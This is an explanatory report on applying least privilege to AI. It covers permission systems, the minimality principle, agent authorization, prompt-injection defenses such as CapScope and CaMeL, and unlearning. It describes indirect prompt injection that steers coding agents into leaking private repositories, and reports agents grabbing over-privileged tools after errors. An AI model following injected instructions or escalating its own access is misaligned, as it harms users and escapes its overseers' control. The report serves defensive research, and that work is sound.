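# Least privilege applied to what an AI can think and do

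## Least privilege and the proposal to apply it to an AI's thinking

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job at hand. A permission is an operation that the system's rules directly allow a program or user to perform. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described an airline booking system that divides permissions in this way. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on the flights that agent is responsible for. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing, so that a police request for a passenger list has to go to a manager with the authority to decide on it.

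Some writers on AI safety have proposed a similar rule for thinking: a first very powerful AI should use the least dangerous thinking that suffices for its task. An administrator can edit a reservation agent's permissions line by line in a table, but an AI's skills are part of the AI itself. Anyone who wanted to restrict those skills would have to find out whether they can be separated, which ones a task needs, and how to confirm that a withheld skill is really gone.

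### The security rule

The rule came out of work on Multics, an operating system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let many people use one computer and share files under controls. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency, a former member of the MIT project. This first version, in a memo of 14 February 1973, applies only to programs, each of which should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer wanted a Multics that someone could certify as secure, and thought good design principles were necessary for this but not enough.

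By August the wording was broader. Saltzer's *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics* applied the rule to every program and every privileged user, and called for the least "amount" of privilege. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder extended it to every user and wrote of "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The change from "amount" to "set" may have been only stylistic, but it matters for the comparison with AI because a set has separate members, and an administrator can remove one without changing the rest.

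Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. A faulty program that cannot write to the payroll file cannot corrupt it. The rule also keeps the possible interactions between privileged programs to the minimum needed for correct operation, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. It also reduces how much has to be audited when something goes wrong. If a passenger list turns up where it should not, the airline has to examine only the few programs and people able to print one. For a designer who can wall off parts of a system, the rule helps decide where to put the walls. Saltzer and Schroeder cited as an example the military's need-to-know rule, under which people receive only the information their task requires.

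They thought their eight design principles, including least privilege, worked best as warnings rather than laws. A design that broke one deserved careful review, in case it had a real problem. Multics itself broke one. Saltzer's list for the system included the rule that access should rest on permission and never on exclusion, because a mistake in an exclusion tends to let someone in without anybody noticing. Yet Multics allowed the owner of a file to admit a whole project team except for one named member. Saltzer kept the feature because listing everyone else by name seemed clumsy.

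Designers relied on principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Designers who cannot rule out mistakes can at least make few of them and limit the damage.

### The minimality principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reasons from a similar starting point about AI in *Minimality principle*, a short wiki entry on LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI. The entry, which he last edited in October 2017, is about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and reason across as many fields as people can.

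Yudkowsky argues that the builders of the first AGI work in extremely dangerous conditions, and that each small increase in its power adds a little to the danger. In his view, they can't avoid the danger by leaving it unused, because other AGIs will follow and one of them could destroy the world within six months. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents this, which is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking. If a kind of thought is dangerous but sometimes unavoidable, the AI should use it as rarely as possible. LessWrong gives the example of searching for strategies across every field of knowledge at once.

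Like Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, Yudkowsky's allows as little as possible while still getting the job done. In his version, the job is a "pivotal act", an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The definition is deliberately strict. According to LessWrong's entry on the term, "pivotal" once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to good events that secure a win or make one far more likely. Raising humanity's chances from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but would not count.

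The strictness rules out many AIs that would be safe to build. One example is an AI that can only prove theorems its operators chose in advance, and whose operators discard each proof once a computer has checked it. This AI might advance mathematics, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable. An AI would qualify if it built devices to scan the brains of fifty researchers and then ran the researchers as software at ten thousand times normal speed. A single day would give each of them about 27 years to work on making AI safe, so they would no longer be racing the rest of the world, though they might still fail.

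That example also shows why Yudkowsky measures danger by the thinking a task requires. The AI in the example needs no detailed understanding of any human mind, though a cautious engineer would probably rank scanning brains with molecular machinery among the riskiest plans because of its physical steps. Asking an AI to solve AI safety for us involves only text, but Yudkowsky ranks it as more dangerous because it calls for an AI that can write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Such an AI could work out how to manipulate the people who check its answers.

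*Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a former website of explanatory articles, describes a proposed AI whose designers keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. The article's reasons for the restriction include preventing the AI from manipulating its programmers and making it harder for the AI to improve itself. The AI could still be extremely good with materials and technology.

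The researcher Richard Ngo has defended the opposite intuition in debate with Yudkowsky, that solving intellectual problems is safer than achieving outcomes in the world. He thinks an AI might come to understand a great deal while having little of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answers that every output of an AI has effects in the world, and that some problems, even if labeled "intellectual", require a powerful mind to think about subjects that make dangerous strategies easy to find once it understands them. Their disagreement is largely about whether the kind of AI that people actually build can be good at understanding without also being good at pursuing goals. It is also hard to settle because nobody can measure dangerous thinking the way an auditor can count permissions.

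Even the least dangerous plan that would suffice may be very dangerous. Yudkowsky has observed that nobody has found a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform while too weak to be a threat and that would still stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay critical of plans for pivotal acts, accepts this but argues that a process spread over many actors would be safer than one laboratory planning to do everything alone, because of how laboratories and militaries would respond to each other. It acknowledges that such a process would require solving a great many coordination problems. This objection is about who acts, and a broad coalition using a powerful AI would have as much reason as a single laboratory to prefer the plan with the least dangerous thinking.

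MIRI itself has since turned to other work. Nate Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2024 MIRI expanded its communications team and started a technical governance program, which in 2025 drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

### Bounded tasks and mild optimization

Two further ideas about how much an AI sets out to do derive from the minimality principle. The first is the task-directed AGI. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, describes this as an AI that follows a series of orders from people, each of limited scope, and can consult its users before and during the work. A "Sovereign", by contrast, pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative and would presumably improve itself as far as it could. An order of limited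 scope needs only limited power, so developers could in principle limit a task-directed AGI to the power its orders require. The entry estimates a modest gain, a reduction in difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A drawback is that a powerful and obedient AI remains a temptation to its users for as long as they use it.

Writing an order of limited scope is harder than it sounds. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses the example of the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. The goal covers one cauldron and ends at a fixed time, and the score cannot exceed 1. But the broomstick maximizes its *expected* score, and it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera might be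 faulty. Another bucket might raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

The fix is to have the broomstick accept any plan $\pi$ whose expected score $U$ is high enough, for instance $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \geq 0.95$, carry it out and stop. This gives the job an end point, but a plan that floods the workshop can still pass the test because the rule doesn't forbid excessive effort.

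The missing property is called "mild optimization". Asked for one pink car, an AI with this property paints one car pink and stops, without trying to raise its chance of success by tiny amounts. Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains that a success threshold such as 0.95 permits this restraint but does not require it. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold, and so, probably, does a plan in which the AI replaces itself with another that maximizes without limit. One partial answer is the quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, which aims for an upper band of outcomes, such as the top 1 percent, without trying to select a particular outcome within it. Rewriting itself as a maximizer is not equally acceptable to a quantilizer, but a quantilizer may fall short of very good long-run outcomes if those are currently improbable.

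Arbital distinguishes mildness from low impact, which means keeping an AI's side effects on the world small. An AI could try so hard to eliminate its side effects that the effort itself caused problems, and any small flaw in the measure of impact would then matter a great deal. The two properties therefore work best together.

Task-direction, mildness and low impact all work at least partly by shaping what an AI wants. In computing, least privilege restricts what a program can do without changing its purposes. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a direct limit on its powers. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes this as "don't run the search", rather than making sure that a search returns the right answer.

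### Abilities and where they come from

The word "capability" has different meanings in computer security and AI research. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names an object, such as a file, and proves that whoever presents it has a right to use that object. In AI research, a capability is something a model can do because of its training, such as translating Finnish or finding a flaw in a program. This report calls the first a *capability token* and the second an *ability*. An administrator can withhold a capability token from a program without changing the program, but withholding an ability means changing the model or interfering with its computation, because the ability is part of the model.

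A neural network is a series of layers containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is noise at first. To train a language model, developers feed the network a stretch of text and compare its prediction of the next word or word fragment with the real one. They then calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and make those changes. After an enormous number of these steps, the network predicts well and has learned grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming. Developers did not write these abilities in as separate parts, and training does not record which weights serve which ability.

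Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. It is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in ability as coming increasingly from post-training.

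A model trained to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) point out in *No More, No Less* that the relevant computations remain in the weights after safety training and output filtering, and some prompts can still trigger them. In the airline example, the reservation agent has agreed not to print the passenger list but still can. They instead treat privilege as the internal computation that a model can access while it answers a request. Lowering the privilege gives the model fewer computations to use for that request. The original weights stay in storage, so the operator can restore the full model for the next request.

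### Protection from the user and from the model

Rauba and colleagues are concerned with misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. They cite an exercise in which researchers probed language models for help with biological attacks and a model gave simple instructions for growing the bacterium that causes plague. They argue that with more than a billion users, a small risk in each conversation adds up. Heise online lists misuse among the three areas of risk in the International AI Safety Report.

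Yudkowsky's concern is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because the danger comes from the model itself, a limit has to meet a different standard than it would against misuse. A good output filter may be enough to prevent misuse, since it keeps harmful text from reaching the user. But a misaligned model's plan for getting around its operators is already a problem while the model is forming it, before a filter can act on any output. The model may also have information about the limit and search for ways around it, or rebuild abilities its developers removed.

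Computer security has long dealt with both sorts of threat. Saltzer's account of Multics describes private compartments, which would let a user run a borrowed program without auditing it and keep it away from certain files. The feature was still incomplete in 1973. The borrowed program is the closest precedent for a misaligned model, but it could not reason about the compartment it was in, as a model might.

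Most experiments on withholding abilities from AI models test protection against people misusing them, while the minimality principle concerns protection against the model itself. If a limit holds against people typing clever prompts, that is only partial evidence that it would hold against the model, because the model in those experiments was not trying to defeat it.

Some people doubt that limits on an AI's thinking are worth having. An unsigned comment below Arbital's description of the AI that may not model minds makes two objections. The first is that the restriction would make the AI so much less useful that hardly anyone would accept it. The second is that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm by another route. Arbital's discussion of mild optimization contains a reply to the second objection,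 based on the security engineering practice of making each part safe on its own, then designing the rest on the assumption that the part is flawed anyway. On that view, a limit on thinking is a fallback in case something is deeply wrong with the AI. The first objection is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how much less useful a given limit makes the AI.

Several components of least privilege already have proposed counterparts in AI. Rauba and colleagues divide the control of a model among a monitor, which collects signals about a request, an allocator, which decides how much privilege the request should get, and an enforcer, which applies the decision inside the model. The enforcer corresponds more closely than the monitor to computer security's reference monitor, the component through which every request for access must pass, though the shared name makes the two monitors easy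 to confuse.

| Working part of least privilege | Proposed counterpart in an AI |
|---|---|
| Separate permissions | Abilities that developers can switch on and off one at a time |
| A guard that checks every request (the reference monitor) | An enforcer that restricts which computations the model can reach |
| A way to decide what a job needs | An allocator that sets a level for each request; for whole plans, the minimality principle |
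| A way to verify what is withheld | Elicitation: determined efforts to bring out an ability that the model does not show by default |
| Need-to-know | Data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of training; limits on modeling minds |
| Limits on indirect effects | Low impact, together with mild optimization |

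## How computers check permissions, and what carries over to AI agents

To enforce least privilege, a computer needs a record of who may do what, and a guard that consults the record. The record is easiest to picture as a table. Each row belongs to a subject, which is a user or a running program, and each column belongs to an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the operations that this subject may perform on this object. Part of the table for the airline booking system might look like this:

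| | Bookings | Passenger list, flight 12 | Payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation agent | make, cancel | | |
| Boarding agent, flight 12 | make, cancel | print | |
| Payroll clerk | | | read, change |

### Access lists and capability tokens

A full table for a large system would have millions of cells, nearly all of them empty, so designers store only the filled cells. They can store them by column, which gives each object an access list of the subjects that may use it. When the boarding agent asks for the passenger list, the system confirms the agent's identity and looks for the agent's name on the access list for that file. The file's owner can see at once who has access, and can withdraw a subject's access by deleting a line.

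Storing the table by row gives each subject a set of capability tokens, an idea that goes back to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. A program presents a token with its request, and the system doesn't need to know who the program is working for. To stop programs from inventing tokens, the operating system can keep the tokens in memory that ordinary programs can't write to, or issue them as numbers too long to guess. A program can also give another program its token, or a weaker version that allows reading but not changing. This makes it easy to delegate a job but harder to withdraw access, because the owner may not know who has copies.

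### The guard

The reference monitor checks programs' requests for access. Those programs must be unable to alter it, and it should be small enough for people to examine completely. Ordinary use doesn't reveal its mistakes, because programs doing their normal work don't make the requests it should refuse.

Checking every request takes time, so some systems check once and save the result. Linux, for example, checks a program's permission when the program opens a file. If the owner later withdraws that permission, the program can usually keep reading the open file. A stricter system would check every request, or update its saved results whenever a permission changes.

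An empty cell in the table means access is denied. This rule is called denial by default, and Saltzer's list for Multics includes it, saying that access should be based on permission and never on exclusion. If an administrator forgets to give the passenger list to the boarding agent, who needs it to work, the agent will report the problem the same morning.

Some jobs need extra permissions for a short time. On Linux and macOS, an administrator can work from an ordinary account and type "sudo" before a command that needs full control of the machine. The sudo program checks whether the user may run that command, usually asks for a password, and then runs only that command with the higher permissions.

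### The confused deputy

A guard can apply its table correctly and still let the wrong thing happen. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a case involving a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept its usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and when one user gave it the name of the billing file, it overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the system checked the compiler's permission instead.

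Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It acts on someone else's behalf but uses its own permissions, so it can do things for people that they aren't allowed to do themselves. The underlying problem is ambient authority, in which a program's permissions apply automatically to whatever it names. The compiler had permission to write in the directory for one purpose but used it for another, and its request didn't indicate which purpose the write was for.

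Capability tokens address this by combining an object's name with the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use that token to write to the file. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct the output there. The compiler would keep a separate token for its statistics and use it only for them.

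### An agent's tools and data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it search the web, send email or run code. The model can't open a file itself. It writes a request with a tool's name and the details of what to do, and ordinary software carries it out. A reference monitor can therefore examine each request before anything happens. The table works unchanged, with agents as the subjects, mailboxes and files as the objects, and tools performing the operations.

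*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's permission should be checked at every tool call, rather than assumed for a whole session because the agent logged in correctly at the start. A single call may involve a person who asked for the task, a model that chose the action, other software that holds the password, and an outside service that receives the request. The check has to establish whose permission the agent is using and what that person delegated. The number of places that need such a check is growing quickly. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

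Agents are also unusually easy to confuse. A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can act as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection. The agent has its user's permissions, so anyone who can put text in front of it can try to use them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where developers store code in projects called repositories. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a "classic" access token that covers repositories. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. The user asks it to summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools on that repository.

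An attacker would want the permissions that the agent doesn't need. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. Anyone who holds GitHub's classic token can use it, as with a capability token, but the classic token doesn't specify a repository. This is ambient authority again, because the model supplies the repository's name and the token works for any repository the user can reach.

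GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the attack. But if the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the assistant needs write access, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who doesn't want to issue a new token for every request will choose a broad one.

An agent's set of tools can grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes the software through which many agents find their tools, and counts over 90 tools on GitHub's official server, including one that deletes files. Almost all the applications that run agents pick up new tools automatically, which is the opposite of denial by default. If an update added a tool for deleting whole repositories, agents would receive it without their users' approval.

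Least privilege is simple to apply to an agent with a narrow job. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden instructions on GitHub, recommends that an agent that sorts issues be able to read them and add labels, but have no token that can change code. It also warns against letting the model's own verdict decide whether a security check passes, because an attacker can influence any text the model writes.

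For agents with varied work, Parkinson and colleagues propose something closer to sudo. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can get more for a limited time, such as an hour to read a repository or 20 minutes to change one. Each temporary permission uses part of a budget, and powerful permissions use more of it. Some combinations are forbidden however much of the budget is left. An agent may not combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send information out or change outside systems, because the three together are enough for a theft like the one at GitHub.

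In the proposal's simulated example, an agent repairing a build first reads the code, then borrows permission to change it and returns that permission after six minutes. This costs 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240. The numbers are illustrative, and it is still unknown whether agents would respond to such prices. The proposal also addresses a problem that sudo doesn't have, which is that an agent that has read a private file still has the contents in its working text after the permission ends. The system therefore records what kinds of data the agent has seen and keeps refusing the forbidden combination until the session ends.

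### The record in ordinary systems

Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions found that the accounts of people and programs used only 1 percent of the permissions they held. Microsoft sells software for managing permissions, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as those kept for emergencies, but the accounts would come close to least privilege only if most of the unused 99 percent were of this kind.

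*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, a 2022 study by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues, examined about 447,000 of the automated scripts that developers use on GitHub to build and test code, and found that 99.8 percent had more permissions than they needed. This is partly because developers can set permissions only for a whole script or a job within it, as *Granite* (2025) explains, so every step in a job can use permissions that only other steps need. A developer who sets no permissions gets the repository's defaults, which can include permission to change almost everything.

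A common alternative for agents is to ask a person to approve each step. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. The figure doesn't show how many requests were unnecessary, and most may have been reasonable. But people who approve nearly everything may stop reading the requests and miss the ones they should refuse.

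### Guards built for agents

A guard outside the model can do better than either a broad token or a stream of approval requests. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built one called CapScope for coding agents. Before the agent opens any project file, a separate model reads the user's request and the file names and predicts which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed upper limit on the agents' permissions. Several agents then share the work. One runs the tests, another edits the code, and each receives only the permissions for its own part. The guard stores these permissions where the models cannot change them and checks every tool call.

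Bouras and colleagues hid malicious instructions in five small programming projects and compared four arrangements, with 75 runs of each:

| Arrangement | Runs in which the attack worked | Runs in which the agents fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 47 | 72 |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 |
| One list of allowed actions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 |

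The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the hidden instructions asked for ordinary steps that nobody had thought to forbid. Denial by default avoids this weakness. The shared list let every agent edit the code because at least one needed to, so the agent that read the hidden instruction could edit it too. CapScope's separate permissions closed that gap but increased the average run time from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because agents kept repeating requests that the guard had refused. The experiment used only one model, and what a job needs would be harder to predict in larger projects.

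CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, goes further and controls what the planning model may read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a short task in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
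2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy accepts only recipients from a trusted source, the interpreter refuses, because this address came from the channel.

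A malicious message in the channel might make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program. The policy check is meant to catch the wrong address. The tags are called "capabilities" in CaMeL, but they travel with pieces of data and record their history, whereas a capability token entitles a program to use an object. Under that policy, the user would have to supply Bob's address even if the request was honest.

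Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel that can be run with or without attacks. In the original evaluation, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defenses, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. CaMeL also reduces the number of AgentDojo tasks completed, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the reduction as comparatively modest.

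CaMeL did worse on ordinary tasks in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it against 629 attacks, and none succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system the paper introduces, completed 59. The comparison ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have affected its score. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Many of the failures occurred because the planning model wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted, not because of security policies.

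Planning without seeing the data is hard, but stronger models are better at it, so CaMeL should reduce their success rate less. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it did on a separate set of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also found that CaMeL leaves a gap when several agents work together, each with its own copy. One agent may pass untrusted data to another as part of an instruction, which the second agent treats as a trusted request from its user. In their version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a copy for each agent, and never with an extension that keeps data separate from instructions as they pass between agents. Most of the successful attacks were against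 two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed.

CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A tool for sending email has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to, but a click on a point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in every situation it might meet. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance without the protection. An attacker still couldn't add steps to a plan, but a deceptive image could lead the agent to choose the wrong step from those already in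 it.

### Whether agents limit themselves

A guard limits what an agent may do, but within that limit the agent may still pick a more powerful tool than the job requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often this happens in 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three of the tools had modest permissions and three had much broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and keeps a log, or write directly to the company database and skip the checks.

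The modest tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, and Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever it used a broad tool before trying all the modest ones. Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

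Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in 5 of the 544 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. People do something similar when they give a program full control of a machine because an ordinary command has failed.

Safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues tested two small models that had received extra training to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but one model's use of broad tools fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent, and the other's rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. A model can learn to refuse harmful tasks without learning to choose narrower tools for harmless ones. Training aimed directly at this problem worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27 percent with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

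An easier approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this with the same 544 scenarios and eight models. They added a label to each tool's description with its permission type and a cost from 1 to 10. As a control, they used labels of the same form that gave the tool's usual response time. In other runs, they told the agent to follow least privilege, with or without the permission labels.

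The permission labels reduced early use of broad tools on every model where it was a substantial problem. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. The response-time labels had no such effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. But most of the improvement came from agents using broad tools later, not from avoiding them. With the labels, many agents tried each modest tool once, got an error each time, and then used a broad tool, even though a second attempt with a modest tool would always have worked.

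This exposes a weakness in the June measure, which stops counting once an agent has tried every modest tool. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 misused broad tools in 18 percent of scenarios before the labels were added, but the figure was 87.3 percent when every use of a broad tool counted. The rates also vary between studies. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9 percent in June and 12.9 percent in October. The order of the tools and the software running the model may have differed between the two.

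Labels combined with the instruction worked best for most models. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1 percent of the scenarios without using a broad tool, up from 18.8 percent. For five of the eight models, however, that figure stayed below a third even under the best arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the five even though it rarely used broad tools, because it often tried each modest tool once, reported the errors and stopped. That is safe in terms of permissions, but it leaves the user's task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are a useful addition to a guard but can't replace one.

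### Requests that never reach the guard

Computer security's methods work well on an agent's tools because every use of a tool begins with a request that other software can refuse. They don't change the model making the request. In the CapScope runs, the model tried to carry out the hidden instruction in 34 of 75 cases, and the guard nearly always blocked the attempt. Bouras and colleagues say explicitly that their system stops the tool call that results from a malicious instruction, but doesn't stop the model from following the instruction.

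A coding assistant with two read-only tools on one GitHub repository has the same weights as one that can rewrite fifty repositories. While it summarizes issues, it can still recognize a security flaw in a bug report, work out how to exploit it, or judge which wording would best persuade the summary's reader. The model has these abilities on every call, whatever the access table contains, and it can use them without sending a request that the reference monitor could check.

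## Why learned abilities do not come as separate permissions

An administrator writes a permission table one entry at a time and can delete any entry without changing the rest. Developers do not write such a table for a language model. They choose the training text, the size of the network and the way to measure errors, then test the model to learn what it can do. If a model is good at finding security flaws, they cannot remove that skill by deleting an entry.

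Developers can still try to remove an ability from a trained model, but the model may lose others that are entangled with it. Abilities are entangled when they share something, so that changing one changes another. They share storage when they rely on the same weights or internal signals, and they share learning when a model can acquire one only through the other. Shared use means that a single ability serves both a purpose developers want and one they fear. Rearranging a network's weights could reduce shared storage, but it would not change shared use.

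### Shared storage

Neural networks rarely have separate neurons, the units that make up a layer, for each skill, so a developer usually cannot delete the neurons for one skill and keep the rest. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated kinds of input. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) discusses one proposed explanation, which is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

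In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping skill at one family recoverable. They could often recover some skill at the other family too. How much of that skill survived depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Two networks with the same design and training data could therefore differ in which skills a developer could separate.

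Many researchers suspected that this kind of sharing makes unlearning harder. Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this directly by varying the entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same.

Researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers varied how much of the training used a form of gradient routing, which steers what a model learns from chosen text into chosen weights. One model had none, one had it throughout, and the other four had it for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of training. On three separate measures, the more gradient routing a model had, the further its internal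 signals for biology moved from its signals for other subjects.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of biology from all six models. They measured damage as the rise in a model's prediction error on unrelated articles, such as those on history and geography. They compared this damage at the point where each model's error on biology had risen by the same amount.

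| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage in the most entangled model, compared with the least entangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to predict biology text badly and other text well | about 4 times as much |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes the internal signals for biology text in random directions and holds the others in place | about 4 times as much |
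| Weight divergence | Moves the weights far from where they started while training on other text | about 1.3 times as much |

The last difference is weak because the error bars overlap. Representation misdirection did very little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold difference there is small in absolute terms. The damage also didn't fall steadily from model to model. With weighted gradient ascent, the six models split into two groups, with the break between 40 and 60 percent.

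Performance fell more on articles about neighboring subjects, including medicine and chemistry, than on the rest. This would matter in practice because a developer who removes dangerous biology probably wants to keep medicine. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed other things besides the entanglement. Still, all six models learned from the same text and went through the same unlearning, so neither the text nor the unlearning can explain the difference.

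Comparing the weights themselves looks more hopeful at first. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad, Wei and colleagues scored the weights of several open models by how much each one contributed to a given behavior. They excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero, a step called pruning. They did this for four abilities: answering harmful requests, refusing them, recognizing them and explaining what is wrong with them. For any two of these abilities, less than 3.3 percent of the weights pruned for either one were also pruned for the other.

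Yet pruning one ability could still damage another. After the researchers heavily pruned the weights for refusing, Qwen2.5-14B became worse at explaining why requests were harmful. When they asked it why a request to pirate software was harmful, its answer was that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no way to remove the recognition of harmful requests without a collapse in the model's general knowledge and the coherence of its writing.

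The small overlap comes partly from the method, which had already set aside the weights that ordinary tasks need. A weight can also matter to two abilities without ranking near the top for both. So a developer can't conclude that two abilities are independent just because their most important weights differ.

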